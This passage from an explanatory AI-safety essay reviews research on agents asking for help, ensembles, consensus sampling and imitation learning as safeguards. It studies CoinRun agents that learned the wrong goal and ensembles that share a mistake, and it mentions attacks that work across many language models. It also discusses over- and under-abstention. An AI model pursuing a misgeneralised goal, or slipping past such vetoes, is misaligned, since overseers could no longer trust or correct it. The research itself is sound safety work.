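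To find out whether better timing was possible, they trained policies directly on the test levels to decide when to request help. A policy given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's network may not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since jbkjr and Langosco had found that the network they analysed was sensitive to the coin in some way they couldn't identify. Still, an agent evidently can't be relied on to be uncertain about a feature it had no reason to track in training.

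*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including other games and simulated robot tasks. The agent could now take back control as well as give it up, but it never interacted with the expert during training. No method came first in more than three environments, and making requests at random was again among the strongest methods. Policies trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, which shows that better policies existed there.

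Danesh and colleagues also reduced the agent's reward when it got help, because an agent that always hands over control is useless. At their largest penalty, such an agent would receive roughly zero reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. It proves that an agent with a mentor can learn well even where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so their per-step averages fall towards zero. The method depends on transferring knowledge between similar states. The CoinRun agent has trouble with this because a level with a moved coin is similar to its training levels in nearly every respect except the coin's position, which is the difference that matters.

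### Ensembles that share a mistake

An ensemble can work without a mentor, but its members have to make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have a 30% chance of having learned the wrong goal. In some unfamiliar situation, models with the right goal choose one action and models with the wrong goal all choose another. The ensemble acts only if all five agree.

If the chances are independent, all five models are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose instead that a shared bias makes all five wrong together in 20% of cases, and that otherwise each is wrong independently 12.5% of the time. Each model on its own is still wrong 30% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all five are wrong is

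0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 20%.

| What the ensemble does | Independent errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the right goal | 16.8% | 41.0% |
| Acts on the wrong goal | 0.24% | 20.0% |
| Stops because the models disagree | 83.0% | 39.0% |

Doubling the ensemble to ten models would reduce the figure for the independent ensemble to about 6 in a million and leave the figure for the biased one at 20%. The biased ensemble may even look like the better product, because it stops less than half as often and does the right thing more than twice as often.

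Models trained on the same data are likely to share a bias, because the data fits more than one behaviour and similar learning methods tend to produce the same one. In CoinRun, for example, Koch, Shah, Armstrong and Trinh, each with different colleagues, trained their own agents on the default levels, and the members of an ensemble built from those agents would all have run past a misplaced coin.

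A participant in a forum discussion suggested that training from different random starting points might produce a useful range of models. Hubinger replied that there was strong evidence that models from the same basic training process are likely to behave in highly correlated ways, and that they vary less as networks get larger. How far this holds is an empirical question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates how to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history or from the behaviour of similar agents. An ensemble of similar agents adds less when such predictions are more accurate.

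Developers could train the members on different data or build them differently, and they wouldn't need to know in advance which member was right. However, variety makes agreement rarer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe this trade-off mathematically for models that generate text or images. Their algorithm takes k models and assumes that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which:

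1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, try again, and give no answer after R attempts.

An answer that only one model would produce is therefore unlikely to be accepted. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With ten attempts (R = 10), if each of those s models gives an unsafe answer once in a million times, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000, however unsafe the other models are.

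The chance of getting no answer is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the probability that a single attempt succeeds and R is the number of attempts. With ten attempts, that is about 11% if Z is 0.2 and about 90% if Z is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They also point out that some attacks work on many language models regardless of who trained them, so models from different companies can share a weakness. If all the models are unsafe for some request, the algorithm is unsafe as well.

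### Imitation by consensus

The strongest guarantee for acting on agreement comes from imitation learning, where a system learns to act as a demonstrator would. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator that keeps many possible models of the demonstrator and updates the weight of each as it sees the demonstrator act. At every step, it considers only the models with the most weight. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

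Suppose two models remain. One assigns 70% to "left" and 30% to "right", while the other assigns 40% and 60%. The imitator goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks in the remaining 30% of cases.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency whose demonstrator recommends restaurants to fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

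Their theorems don't require the environment to restart after a mistake, as earlier guarantees for imitation did. Let w be the weight that the imitator initially gives to the true model of the demonstrator, and α the threshold that decides which models it takes seriously. The true model stays among those it considers for ever with probability at least

1 − α/w.

As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remains unlikely with the imitator, though the bound is much looser. The probability of asking shrinks over time. If θₜ is that probability at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

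|A|α⁻³(24/w + 12).

A small α makes the imitator safer but makes this limit much weaker. In the travel example α is 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. But the limit on the sum is then about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is uninformative because a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low number of requests in the experiment, though that result is encouraging.

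The guarantee assumes that the true model is in the collection from the start and that α is well below that model's weight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is often unrealistic and that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α. Five networks trained on the same data have no such guarantee, because all five may be wrong. Hubinger liked that the true model always has to approve an action, but he doubted that ordinary training could produce anything like the required set of leading models.

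Where the assumptions hold, the imitator does well under either definition, because its base objective is to act as the demonstrator does and its behaviour is about as acceptable as the demonstrator's. Practical methods use the same idea without the guarantee. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) trains its models with a procedure that gives control to an expert when ensemble members disagree too much or the learner's action is too far from the expert's.

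### The cost of stopping

Frequent vetoes and requests make a system less useful, but the loss can be small. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), giving language-model agents the option to quit risky or ambiguous tasks made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. Choosing when to hold back is harder. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Even on pairs where a model could do the task, the median agent failed to hold back 41% of the time.

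*Learning When to Stop* (2026) sets two requirements for a policy that can stop: it should rarely stop in its training environment, and it should match an expert's performance whenever it acts in a new one. These requirements cover usefulness and the quality of the agent's actions, but they don't ensure that stopping is safe. For example, a controller that halts halfway through a chemical reaction may cause the accident that stopping was meant to prevent.

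The usual reply is that a system should fall back on a safe action or a competent person instead of stopping. That requires a safe action to exist at the moment of the veto. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment, such as by moving the paddle up in Pong. They note that the critical error behind a lost point often came hundreds of frames earlier, and that an overseer would need to understand the game much better to prevent that kind of failure.
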